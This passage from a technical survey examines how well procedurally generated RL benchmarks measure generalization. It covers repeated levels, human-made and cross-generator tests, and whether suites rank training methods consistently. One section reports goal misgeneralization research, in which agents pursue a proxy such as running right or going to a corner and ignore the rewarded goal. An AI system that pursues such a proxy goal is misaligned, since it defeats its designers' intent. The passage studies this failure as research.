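Most of the suites described so far use the same program to generate training and test levels. If an agent trains on seeds 0 to 199 and is tested on other seeds, the test levels still come from the distribution it trained on. They contain the same kinds of enemies and objects, arranged by the same rules. A high score on held-out levels therefore shows that the agent can play one kind of level, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on other kinds.

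The usual reply is that agents trained on few levels fail even on held-out levels from the same generator. PPO agents trained on 200 Heist levels did no better than random play on new ones, and a benchmark that didn't test for this would be worse. But the objection that held-out levels aren't new enough matters more once agents do well on them. In BossFight, the best agent's return was almost the same on training levels and on the full distribution, which doesn't show how it would do against a boss that the generator never makes.

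### New seeds can repeat old levels

A new seed doesn't always give a new level. If a generator picks among *N* levels with equal probability and an agent trains on *n* random seeds, the expected share of levels it has already seen is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

A 3 × 3 grid has 192 possible spanning-tree mazes, so 200 training seeds cover about 65% of them. An agent that memorized its training mazes and failed on all others would still solve about 65% of the test mazes. A 4 × 4 grid has 100,352 possible mazes, so 200 seeds cover only about 0.2% of them. If the generator makes some mazes more often than others, repeats are generally more common, because the likely mazes turn up in both the training and test sets.

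Whether a held-out level is new also depends on what counts as the same level. If the generator also places the start and goal in random cells, the 3 × 3 grid has 192 wall layouts × 9 starts × 8 goals = 13,824 levels, and 200 seeds cover only 1.4% of them. But in 65% of tests, the agent would already have seen the wall layout in training and would only have to find a route between a different pair of cells.

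Moulin and Elbers treat CoinRun as safe from this problem because, they say, two of its seeds never give the same level. Different seeds don't guarantee different levels, since two streams of random numbers can lead to the same choices, but CoinRun has so many possible levels that repeats should be rare. For any generator, a researcher can store a fingerprint of each training level and throw out test levels that match one.

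### The moved coin

Even if no two levels are alike, they may all share a feature that the agent learns to rely on. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end, so an agent that runs to the right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

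Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new kind of level but uses them to pursue something other than what earned the reward in training. An agent that fell into the first chasm would have a capability failure instead. The return is low in both cases, so the researcher has to look at what the agent does to tell them apart.

A moderate score can also hide the problem, because the coin is often in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of them, and a script that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.5%. With that many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but it may arise because the agent avoids monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin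 visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and the critic of the same agent had learned different substitutes for the coin. Across 950 images, the critic predicted the most reward at the end of the level, and whether the coin was visible made no significant difference. They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached this wall, it kept moving right, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall.

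The team found similar behaviour in altered versions of two other Procgen games:

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | cheese in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Maze | a yellow line as the goal | a yellow gem and a red line | usually went to the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and Chests, based on Heist | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected every key before opening the last chest |

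In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests. Going after every key was a good strategy in training, when keys were scarce, but half the keys in the test levels are useless.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. In Maze, however, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region during training.

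### Why ordinary held-out levels miss this

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) sorts levels into two kinds. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the substitute goal is also best for the real one. In a distinguishing level, at least one such policy does badly at the real goal. Ordinary CoinRun produces only non-distinguishing levels. An agent that runs right and an agent that seeks the coin can get identical scores on all of them, so testing on more seeds doesn't help tell the two agents apart.

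Average scores can hide the problem even when the generator makes some levels that would reveal it. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in 1% of levels, and an agent fails on all of these and succeeds on the rest. It scores 99% on both training and held-out levels, so there is no generalization gap. A test on 100 levels has a 37% chance of including no levels with a moved coin.

Training barely penalizes the wrong goal either, because learning the real goal would raise this agent's average by only one percentage point. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and suppose training finds some policy within ε of the best average return. If the share of distinguishing levels is no more than ε, that policy may pursue the wrong goal.

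They then measured how common distinguishing levels must be in training for agents to learn the intended goal, using three gridworld games and 256 distinguishing test levels. When training levels were sampled at random, agents that had to find cheese, usually in a corner, learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of Keys and Chests, but only 1% in a game where the cheese usually lies on a dish.

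Some level-selection methods did better. They favour levels with high regret, meaning the best possible return on a level minus the agent's return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so the methods keep selecting these levels for training. In the corner game, all the methods tested worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. One of them, ACCEL, makes small random edits to high-regret levels. Given the exact best return for each level, it worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. When it estimated regret from the returns that agents had achieved, it did worse than random level sampling in Keys and Chests.

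### Levels designed by people

Human-designed levels are a natural source of new test levels, since designers don't follow the generator's rules. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on four arcade games, generating a new level for every episode. They then tested the agents on other generated levels and on five human-made levels per game. The table shows the agents with the best results on the hardest generated levels. The human-made column is an average over the five levels, calculated from the team's results.

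| Game | Hardest generated levels | Human-made levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 32.4 of a possible 51.8 (63%) | 28.4 of 46.0 (62%) |
| Zelda | 4.5 of 6.9 (66%) | 2.4 of 8.4 (29%) |
| Boulderdash | 8.3 of 29.8 (28%) | 7.0 of 50.0 (14%) |
| Frogs | 0.57 of 1 (57%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The Solarfox result comes from a single training run. In the other three games, the agents got a much smaller share of the possible score on human-made levels, and in Frogs they never won.

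In Zelda, the kind of training level seems to have mattered more than the number. Agents that trained on one human-made level scored −0.58 on the fifth human-made level, where random play scores 0.18. Those that trained on the first four scored 1.91. Agents that trained on generated levels played far more levels but scored 0.96 at best. This is only one test level, but it suggests that a few levels of the right kind can help more than an unlimited number of others.

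Human-designed mazes have become a standard test in research on level-selection methods. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced several of them along with the PAIRED method. Its first tests changed only the number of blocks in the maze and turned out to be easy. Mazes called Labyrinth and Maze were much harder, and PAIRED's agents solved them in 40% and 18% of trials. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes Labyrinth as a spiral and Maze as a branching maze in which the agent has to back out of dead ends. *TRACED* (2025) reports that its method solved Labyrinth 93% of the time, compared with 10% for random level sampling.

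A program that places blocks at random could produce a spiral. But there are about 10³⁹ ways to place 40 blocks on a 13 × 13 board, so an agent will almost certainly never see a particular spiral in training. A level can therefore be new to the agent even if the generator could make it. The hand-made levels in Kinetix are new in this sense.

Tests can also use larger levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), which introduced ACCEL, tested agents on generated mazes of 51 × 51 squares, with episodes about ten times as long as in training. ACCEL's agents solved more than half of these mazes, but no more than about 8% of 101 × 101 mazes. A larger maze contains little that looks new to an agent that sees only nearby squares, but it is harder because the agent must remember where it has been and keep exploring for thousands of steps.

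Researchers have published results on some fixed test mazes since 2020 and can choose methods that happen to suit those mazes. Generated mazes don't have this weakness. The 2020 Procgen competition also avoided it by using unreleased games, but it tested training methods rather than finished agents.

### Levels from another generator

A second generator can supply as many new test levels as a researcher wants. Jestel and colleagues tested each of their simulated robots on 1,000 maps from each of their four generators. The table gives the full results, as the percentage of maps on which the robot reached its goal, averaged over three training runs:

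| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Wave function collapse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| Mazes | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Wave function collapse | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The robots from the first row have the worst average across the four generators. In mazes, they drove straight at the goal and hit a wall 96.7% of the time. Yet they would look like the best of the specialists if they were tested only on new maps of the kind they trained on.

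Robots trained in mazes learned to drive at a speed that suited corridors. When there were no walls nearby, they overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out.

Novelty explains only part of the trouble with mazes, since even robots trained on all four kinds of map failed in almost a quarter of the mazes. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues also gave such robots directions along a route from a path-planning program, and success in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. The robots could already handle narrow corridors but were bad at planning long detours.

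### Measuring the distance from training

Researchers want to measure how far a test level is from the training levels. Justesen and colleagues tried this by recording the contents of every square in 1,000 generated levels per game. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each level as a point in two dimensions, and added the human-made levels. In Boulderdash, all five human-made levels were far from the generated ones. One human-made Frogs level was also an outlier because it has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces.

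These distances don't predict the scores well. The other four Frogs levels were near a group of generated levels, and the agents still lost on all four. In Zelda, no level was an outlier, but the agents' share of the possible score fell by more than half.

Levels can look alike but require different actions. In a corridor of nine squares with the agent in the middle and a coin at the right end, moving the coin to the left end changes only two squares of the picture but reverses the best move. Repainting the corridor changes every pixel but not the best move.

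Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, give the example of a maze with a locked door and a key. The agent can treat the door as a wall if there is another route to the goal, but it has to fetch the key first if the door blocks the only route. ACCEL assumes that levels a few small edits apart have similar regret, but a single wall can break this assumption when a maze has doors.

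A better measure might be the share of situations where the best action differs between two levels. For the corridor, this would be 0 after repainting and 1 after moving the coin. But the researcher would need to know the best policy for both levels, and two mazes with different walls may have few situations in common. Repainting would also count as no change, although a new visual theme was enough to make agents fail in Obstacle Tower.

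If a measure gives the same distance between two generators in both directions, it also can't predict when transfer will work better one way than the other. Jestel and colleagues' robots succeeded on 84.6% of maps when trained on mazes and tested on scattered obstacles, but on 3.3% when trained on scattered obstacles and tested on mazes.

### Tests that are too different

Harder tests raise the opposite worry, that a failure may not show poor generalization. Training on yellow lines gave the agents no information about whether the colour or the shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues count choosing the yellow gem as a mistake only if the designer wanted lines. The test meets Irpan and Song's condition that a single policy can be optimal on all training and test levels, since "go to the line" works on both, but "go to anything yellow" works just as well in training.

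A test like this measures which features a network tends to pick up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with 108 agents. Each agent had learned to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, and some had then trained on a second object. Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object they reached first.

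The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found with the yellow gem. The two studies used different objects and training, so a result for one pair of objects does not reliably predict the result for another. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so two agents with the same final task can behave differently on new objects.

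The same criticism applies to the standard moved-coin test, because the coin is always at the end of the level in training. It applies less to the gridworld results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. When 1% of the training levels had the cheese away from the corner, the agents had evidence of the real goal, but with random level sampling they still learned to go to the corner.

A test can also be too hard to show which training method generalizes better. On several of the hand-designed gridworld problems in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), agents from all four methods had a success rate of zero, whereas on another problem the rates ranged from 6% to 62%. A success rate of zero may mean that the agents generalize badly, that the problem is too difficult for this kind of agent, or that it has no solution.

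Training a separate agent on levels of the test kind helps to show whether a low score reflects a failure to generalize or the difficulty of the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this because some of their test levels have no solution, and used the result to estimate the highest return to expect. In the robot study, the robots trained in mazes serve the same purpose. They solved 75.1% of new mazes, so the same network and training method can learn to solve most of them. The robots trained on open maps solved 3.3%, and this low score is therefore mainly a failure to generalize.

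## Whether the suites agree on which methods are better

Researchers use these suites mainly to compare training methods, and they often describe the winner as better at generalization. A high score on one suite isn't enough to support that claim. If a method beats the baseline on Procgen but not on Craftax, it may help only in some kinds of environment, or one of the comparisons may be unreliable.

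### Two checks on a score

Construct validity is the extent to which a score measures the ability researchers say it measures. An arithmetic test made up of long word problems has poor construct validity, because a pupil who is good at sums but reads slowly will get a low mark.

Two checks follow from this definition. If two suites both measure generalization, a method that improves it should do well on both, so methods should rank in roughly the same order on each. If a score measures only generalization, other changes, such as a longer search for good training settings, shouldn't raise it much. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. The arithmetic test fails the second check because reading lessons would raise pupils' marks.

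### PPO against Rainbow

PPO and Rainbow are the two methods that researchers have compared on the most suites. Rainbow stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, while PPO uses each batch for a few updates and then discards it. The table combines the Procgen comparison by Cobbe and colleagues with results from earlier sections:

| Test | Training budget | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
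| Procgen, hard mode | 200 million steps | more consistent | much better in several games |
| Sonic, with practice on the training levels | unlimited practice, then 1 million steps | 3,128 | 2,969 |
| Sonic, without practice | 1 million steps | 1,489 | 2,749 |
| Obstacle Tower, new layouts after 100 towers | 20 million steps | 0.8 floors | 3.4 floors |
| Crafter, return | 1 million steps | 4.2 | 5.0 |

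Rainbow leads in all three tests with 20 million steps or fewer, which makes sense for a method that reuses its experience. PPO does relatively better with more training. But the suites also differ in many other ways. On Crafter, the order depends on the measure, since PPO had a slightly higher achievement score.

The Procgen comparison also depended heavily on tuning. With Rainbow's default settings, agents struggled to learn anything useful. Cobbe and colleagues got much better results by running eight copies of the training program in parallel and averaging their updates, but they could not explain why Rainbow still did badly in some games. They used three training runs. Because they trained and tested on the full level distribution, the comparison measures how fast the methods learn, not how well they generalize from a few levels.

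### Prioritized level replay on Procgen

Prioritized level replay (PLR) changes only which training level the agent plays next. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2021), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, reasoned that an agent has most to learn from levels where its critic predicts the reward badly. The critic learns to predict no reward on levels the agent always fails and success on levels the agent has mastered, so its errors are largest on levels the agent has only begun to solve.

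After each episode, PLR records the average size of the critic's errors on that level. It ranks the levels by this score and picks the level with rank *r* with a probability proportional to

$$r^{-1/\beta}$$

On Procgen, β was 0.1, so the second-ranked level was 1/2¹⁰, or about a thousandth, as likely to be chosen as the first. PLR made a tenth of its choices without the ranking, favouring levels that the agent hadn't played for a long time because their scores were out of date. Once the agent had played all 200 training levels, about 90% of its episodes therefore went to whichever level had the largest errors at the time.

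Under the easy protocol, with ten training runs per game, PLR's average return on new levels was 128% of PPO's. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Jiang and colleagues also combined PLR with UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the training images, and reached 176% of PPO's average return.

### How the choice of scale changes a ranking

These percentages depend on dividing each game's return by PPO's, and the choice of scale can decide which method wins. Suppose method X scores 6 in one game and 12 in another, and method Y scores 8 and 9. If we divide by maximum scores of 10 and 40 and average the results, Y leads by 0.51 to 0.45. If the second game's maximum is 12 instead, X leads by 0.80 to 0.78. X is two points behind in the first game and three ahead in the second, so it wins when 3/*M* is greater than 2/10, or when the second maximum *M* is below 15.

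The same thing happens with real results. The second column of the table below gives the percentages that Jiang and colleagues report, and the third is calculated from their returns for each game, using Procgen's own normalization constants. Mixreg is another method that alters the training data.

| Method | Average return relative to PPO | Mean normalized return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0.32 |
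| Mixreg | 114% | 0.37 |
| UCB-DrAC | 130% | 0.38 |
| PLR | 128% | 0.41 |
| UCB-DrAC with PLR | 176% | 0.52 |

UCB-DrAC is slightly ahead of PLR on the first scale and behind it on the second, in large part because of Dodgeball, where PPO scored 1.7 and UCB-DrAC 5.1. Tripling PPO's return there adds 12.5 percentage points to UCB-DrAC's average across the 16 games on the first scale. It adds only 0.012 on the second, Procgen's own, because the best possible return in Dodgeball is 19. PLR also benefits from the first scale. It raised the return in BigFish from 3.7 to 10.9, which accounts for about 43% of its total gain over PPO on that scale.

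### The reanalysis of Procgen results

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) reanalysed easy-mode results for PPO and five methods presented as improvements on it, including PLR, UCB-DrAC and PPG, using ten training runs per game for each method. They advise against dividing scores by PPO's return, because a few games with very large ratios can dominate the average.

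They also asked how likely a method is to beat one that it claimed to improve on. In each game, they paired every training run of method X with every run of method Y. If X has *N* runs and Y has *K*, and X wins *W* of the pairings and ties *T* of them, X's probability of improvement in that game is

$$\frac{W + T/2}{NK}$$

If X's three runs on one game score 5, 7 and 9 and Y's score 4, 6 and 8, X wins six of the nine pairings, which gives 0.67 for that game. The overall figure is the average over all games.

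In a randomly chosen game, UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, although its inventors had claimed an improvement. Several other methods claimed as improvements had a 50% to 70% chance of beating the method they were compared with.

A method with a figure in that range can still be a real improvement. For example, a method that always wins in four of the 16 games and always ties in the other 12 has a probability of improvement of (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 16 = 0.625. The measure also ignores the size of each win. The reanalysis therefore undermines the claim that each new method is better on Procgen as a whole, but some of the methods may be much better in a few games.

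### PLR and ACCEL on Kinetix and Craftax

PLR's success on Procgen did not carry over reliably to other suites. In preliminary runs on Kinetix, Matthews and colleagues found that neither PLR nor ACCEL, which edits selected levels, did significantly better than random level sampling on the hand-made test levels. Selecting levels by learnability did do significantly better than random sampling on those levels.

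But the method called PLR on Kinetix was quite different from the Procgen version. It scored levels with an estimate of regret instead of the critic's average error, and it chose from 8,000 stored levels with β set to 1. With these settings, the top-ranked level gets about 10% of the score-based choices, compared with 99.9% on Procgen. PLR also had a different task on Kinetix, where it had to find useful levels among an unlimited supply of mostly trivial or impossible ones. On Procgen, it sets how often to repeat 200 usable levels.

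Matthews and colleagues trained agents on Craftax for a billion steps with each level-selection method, with ten training runs per method, and tested them on 20 ordinary worlds. Only plain PLR significantly beat random level sampling. Robust PLR, a variant that learns only from the levels it has selected, had done better than plain PLR in mazes, but on Craftax it did about as well as random sampling.

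Matthews and colleagues think the reason may be that Craftax's generator reliably makes good, solvable worlds, so learning from unselected ones does no harm. Robust PLR also made fewer updates to its network, because all the methods had the same number of game steps and it uses some of its steps only to evaluate worlds.

None of the three versions of ACCEL did better than random sampling. The version that swapped arbitrary map squares did worst. Its agents found a diamond in over 30% of episodes on the edited worlds but in 7% on ordinary ones, perhaps because the edits had made the worlds easier.

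### Fourteen methods on five walking robots

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) is the most direct recent check. It compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain on five simulated four-legged robots. On each robot, every method used the same PPO learner and the same number of training steps, and had five training runs. A terrain has eight parameters, including slope, step height and gap width. The robot succeeds if it doesn't fall and ends up far enough from its starting point.

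They tested the robots on random terrains at a quarter of full difficulty, and on seven held-out families of terrain, such as regular stairs and trenches. The table shows the success rates of six methods on three of the robots, in percent, with random terrains first and held-out terrains second:

| Method | Go1 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random level sampling | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
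| Random sampling of easy levels only | 61.6 / 38.6 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3 / 45.8 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 45.9 / 38.3 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 / 45.1 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| A PAIRED variant | 24.6 / 21.1 | 27.4 / 35.2 | 17.9 / 23.2 |

The terrain curriculum, a standard technique in robotics, makes a terrain harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and easier when they barely move.

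The second row is a control that samples easy levels at random, which tests whether careful selection matters. ACCEL also starts from easy levels, but then selects and edits them. On Go1's random terrains, ACCEL scores 19 points more than ordinary random sampling, but the control scores higher still, so ACCEL's gain is not good evidence for its selection and editing. On held-out terrain, ACCEL beats the control by 6.5 points, so its selection and editing seem to help there.

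Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. For *n* methods, it is

$$1-\frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between method *i*'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. These correlations are calculated from the average scores of all 14 methods:

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Go1 and Barkour, random terrains | 0.86 |
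| Go1, random and held-out terrains | 0.65 |
| Barkour, random and held-out terrains | 0.55 |
| Go1 and Spot, random terrains | −0.61 |

The methods rank similarly on Go1 and Barkour when the terrains are random, more similarly than they do on either robot alone when the kind of terrain changes. The ranking on Spot is nearly the reverse of the ranking on Go1. Part of the reversal may be noise, because all the methods are within 3.8 points of each other on Spot's random terrains. But on Spot's held-out terrains, one PAIRED variant did significantly better than every other method except a second PAIRED variant, which reached 21.0%. On another robot, Go2, the first variant succeeded on only 0.2% of random terrains.

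Gilewicz and colleagues also counted how often each method was either the best or not significantly worse than the best. Across 20 combinations of robot and test, the terrain curriculum met this standard 13 times, ACCEL 11 times and random level sampling never. No method met it every time. If changing the robot can change the order of the methods this much within one simulator, changing the suite probably will too.

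### Exploration bonuses

Researchers have found that exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, help in simple generated environments that give no reward until the agent completes the task. These have mostly been gridworlds such as MiniGrid. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues considered it an open question whether the bonuses would also help in games as complex as Procgen's.

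In NetHack, the original baseline agents could not reliably find the Oracle, with or without an exploration bonus. Matthews and colleagues tested three exploration bonuses on Craftax. Random network distillation (RND) rewards observations that a network predicts badly, and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) rewards errors in a learned model of the game. Neither improved on PPO. E3B rewards situations unlike those earlier in the same episode. It had previously beaten other bonuses in generated environments, but it significantly lowered the return on Craftax.

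Rewards come often in Craftax, so an exploration bonus may only distract the agent. In a MiniGrid task with several locked rooms, however, an agent without a bonus may never receive a reward to learn from.

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, trained agents without the game's rewards. Their bonus, C-TeC, rewards an agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict. On Craftax-Classic, agents trained only on C-TeC unlocked more achievements than agents trained only on RND, ICM or E3B. This is consistent with the earlier Craftax result, since a bonus can help an agent discover things without raising its return when the game already provides rewards.

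The ranking also changed between tasks. Mohamed and colleagues compared C-TeC with ETD, a bonus for reaching states many steps from those the agent has already visited in the episode. C-TeC explored more with a simulated humanoid in a maze, ETD did better with a robot arm, and the two were about equal with a four-legged robot. C-TeC did clearly better in Crafter.

### Testing the explanations

Differences in ability explain some of these disagreements well. The robot results are the best evidence, because the ranking changed between the two kinds of terrain even though the learner and the number of steps were the same.

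The training budget also affects how methods rank. On Craftax, PPO with and without memory and the three exploration bonuses all scored about the same after a million steps. After a billion, PPO with memory was clearly ahead and E3B behind. Methods given the same number of steps may still have different budgets. Robust PLR made fewer updates on Craftax, and the PAIRED methods in the robot study simulated twice as many steps as the others because they also train a second agent, whose steps weren't counted.

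Unequal tuning is common and hard to rule out. Mohamed and colleagues tried several versions of C-TeC and kept the best, but ran ETD with its published settings. Agarwal and colleagues found a related problem on an Atari benchmark, where the published score for a method called CURL was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When they scored an older method, DER, the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. In Procgen's 2020 competition, one team kept the baseline's basic algorithm and more than doubled its score, a larger gain than most new methods achieve.

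Using too few training runs can also make the wrong method look best. On the same Atari benchmark, a reliable median score required 50 to 100 runs per method, but most papers used three to five. In the robot study, a PAIRED variant averaged 70.3% on one robot, while the best method averaged 91.2%. With only five runs, the variant's results varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant, so it was still included in the leading group. Another method averaged 90.2% but was significantly worse than the best because its results were very consistent. Noise of this kind can't explain large, repeatable differences, such as the PAIRED variant's results on Spot and Go2.

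The evidence for overuse of the same benchmark is weaker. Taboga and colleagues warn that researchers who test on the same suites for years may end up with methods that suit only those suites. Chance alone could create some of this effect. Suppose 20 teams each test a method that is exactly as good as PPO, and each team's estimate has a standard error of 0.02 in normalized return. The best of the 20 will look about 0.037 better than PPO on average, even if every team reports honestly. New training runs would expose this false improvement. But a method that really is better only on Procgen's 16 games would keep its lead in new runs, so researchers would need to test it on new games to detect the problem.

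The choice of tasks within a suite can also change which method comes first. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared methods that learn from recorded data on 8,000 randomly drawn sets of 10 to 20 tasks. Each of three algorithms came clearly first on some of these sets. Results on larger random sets were less likely to contradict those on the full benchmark. Procgen papers that report only some of the 16 games may therefore rank methods differently than they would with all 16.

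### When suites should disagree

Suites that measure different abilities should rank methods differently. Procgen's usual protocol tests what an agent can learn from 200 levels, while Craftax gives the agent new worlds throughout training and mostly tests whether it can survive and make progress through a long game. A method that reduces memorization should therefore help more on Procgen.

This defends the suites well, but it doesn't justify broad claims based on one of them. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers explain how a benchmark corresponds to the mathematical problem they want to study and rely less on simple rankings. For Procgen, that would mean describing a gain as better performance on new seeds after training on 200 levels, a much narrower claim than better generalization.

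To find out why two suites disagree, researchers could run the same methods on both and change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different abilities | the disagreement remains after equal tuning and many more training runs, and other tests of each ability give the same order |
| Different budgets | the order changes during training, and the suites agree when agents have had comparable amounts of practice |
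| Unequal tuning | the order changes when every method gets the same search for settings on each suite |
| Too few training runs | a second set of runs produces a different winner |
| Overuse of one benchmark | newer methods lose their lead on newly made games of the same kind |

Such a study is practical on the faster suites. If researchers compared six methods, running each once with each of 20 settings and then ten more times with its best settings, they would need 180 runs. On Craftax, where a billion steps of PPO take about an hour, this would take one GPU roughly a week. In Procgen's easy mode, one run on all 16 games takes about 48 GPU-hours, so the study would take eight GPUs about 45 days.
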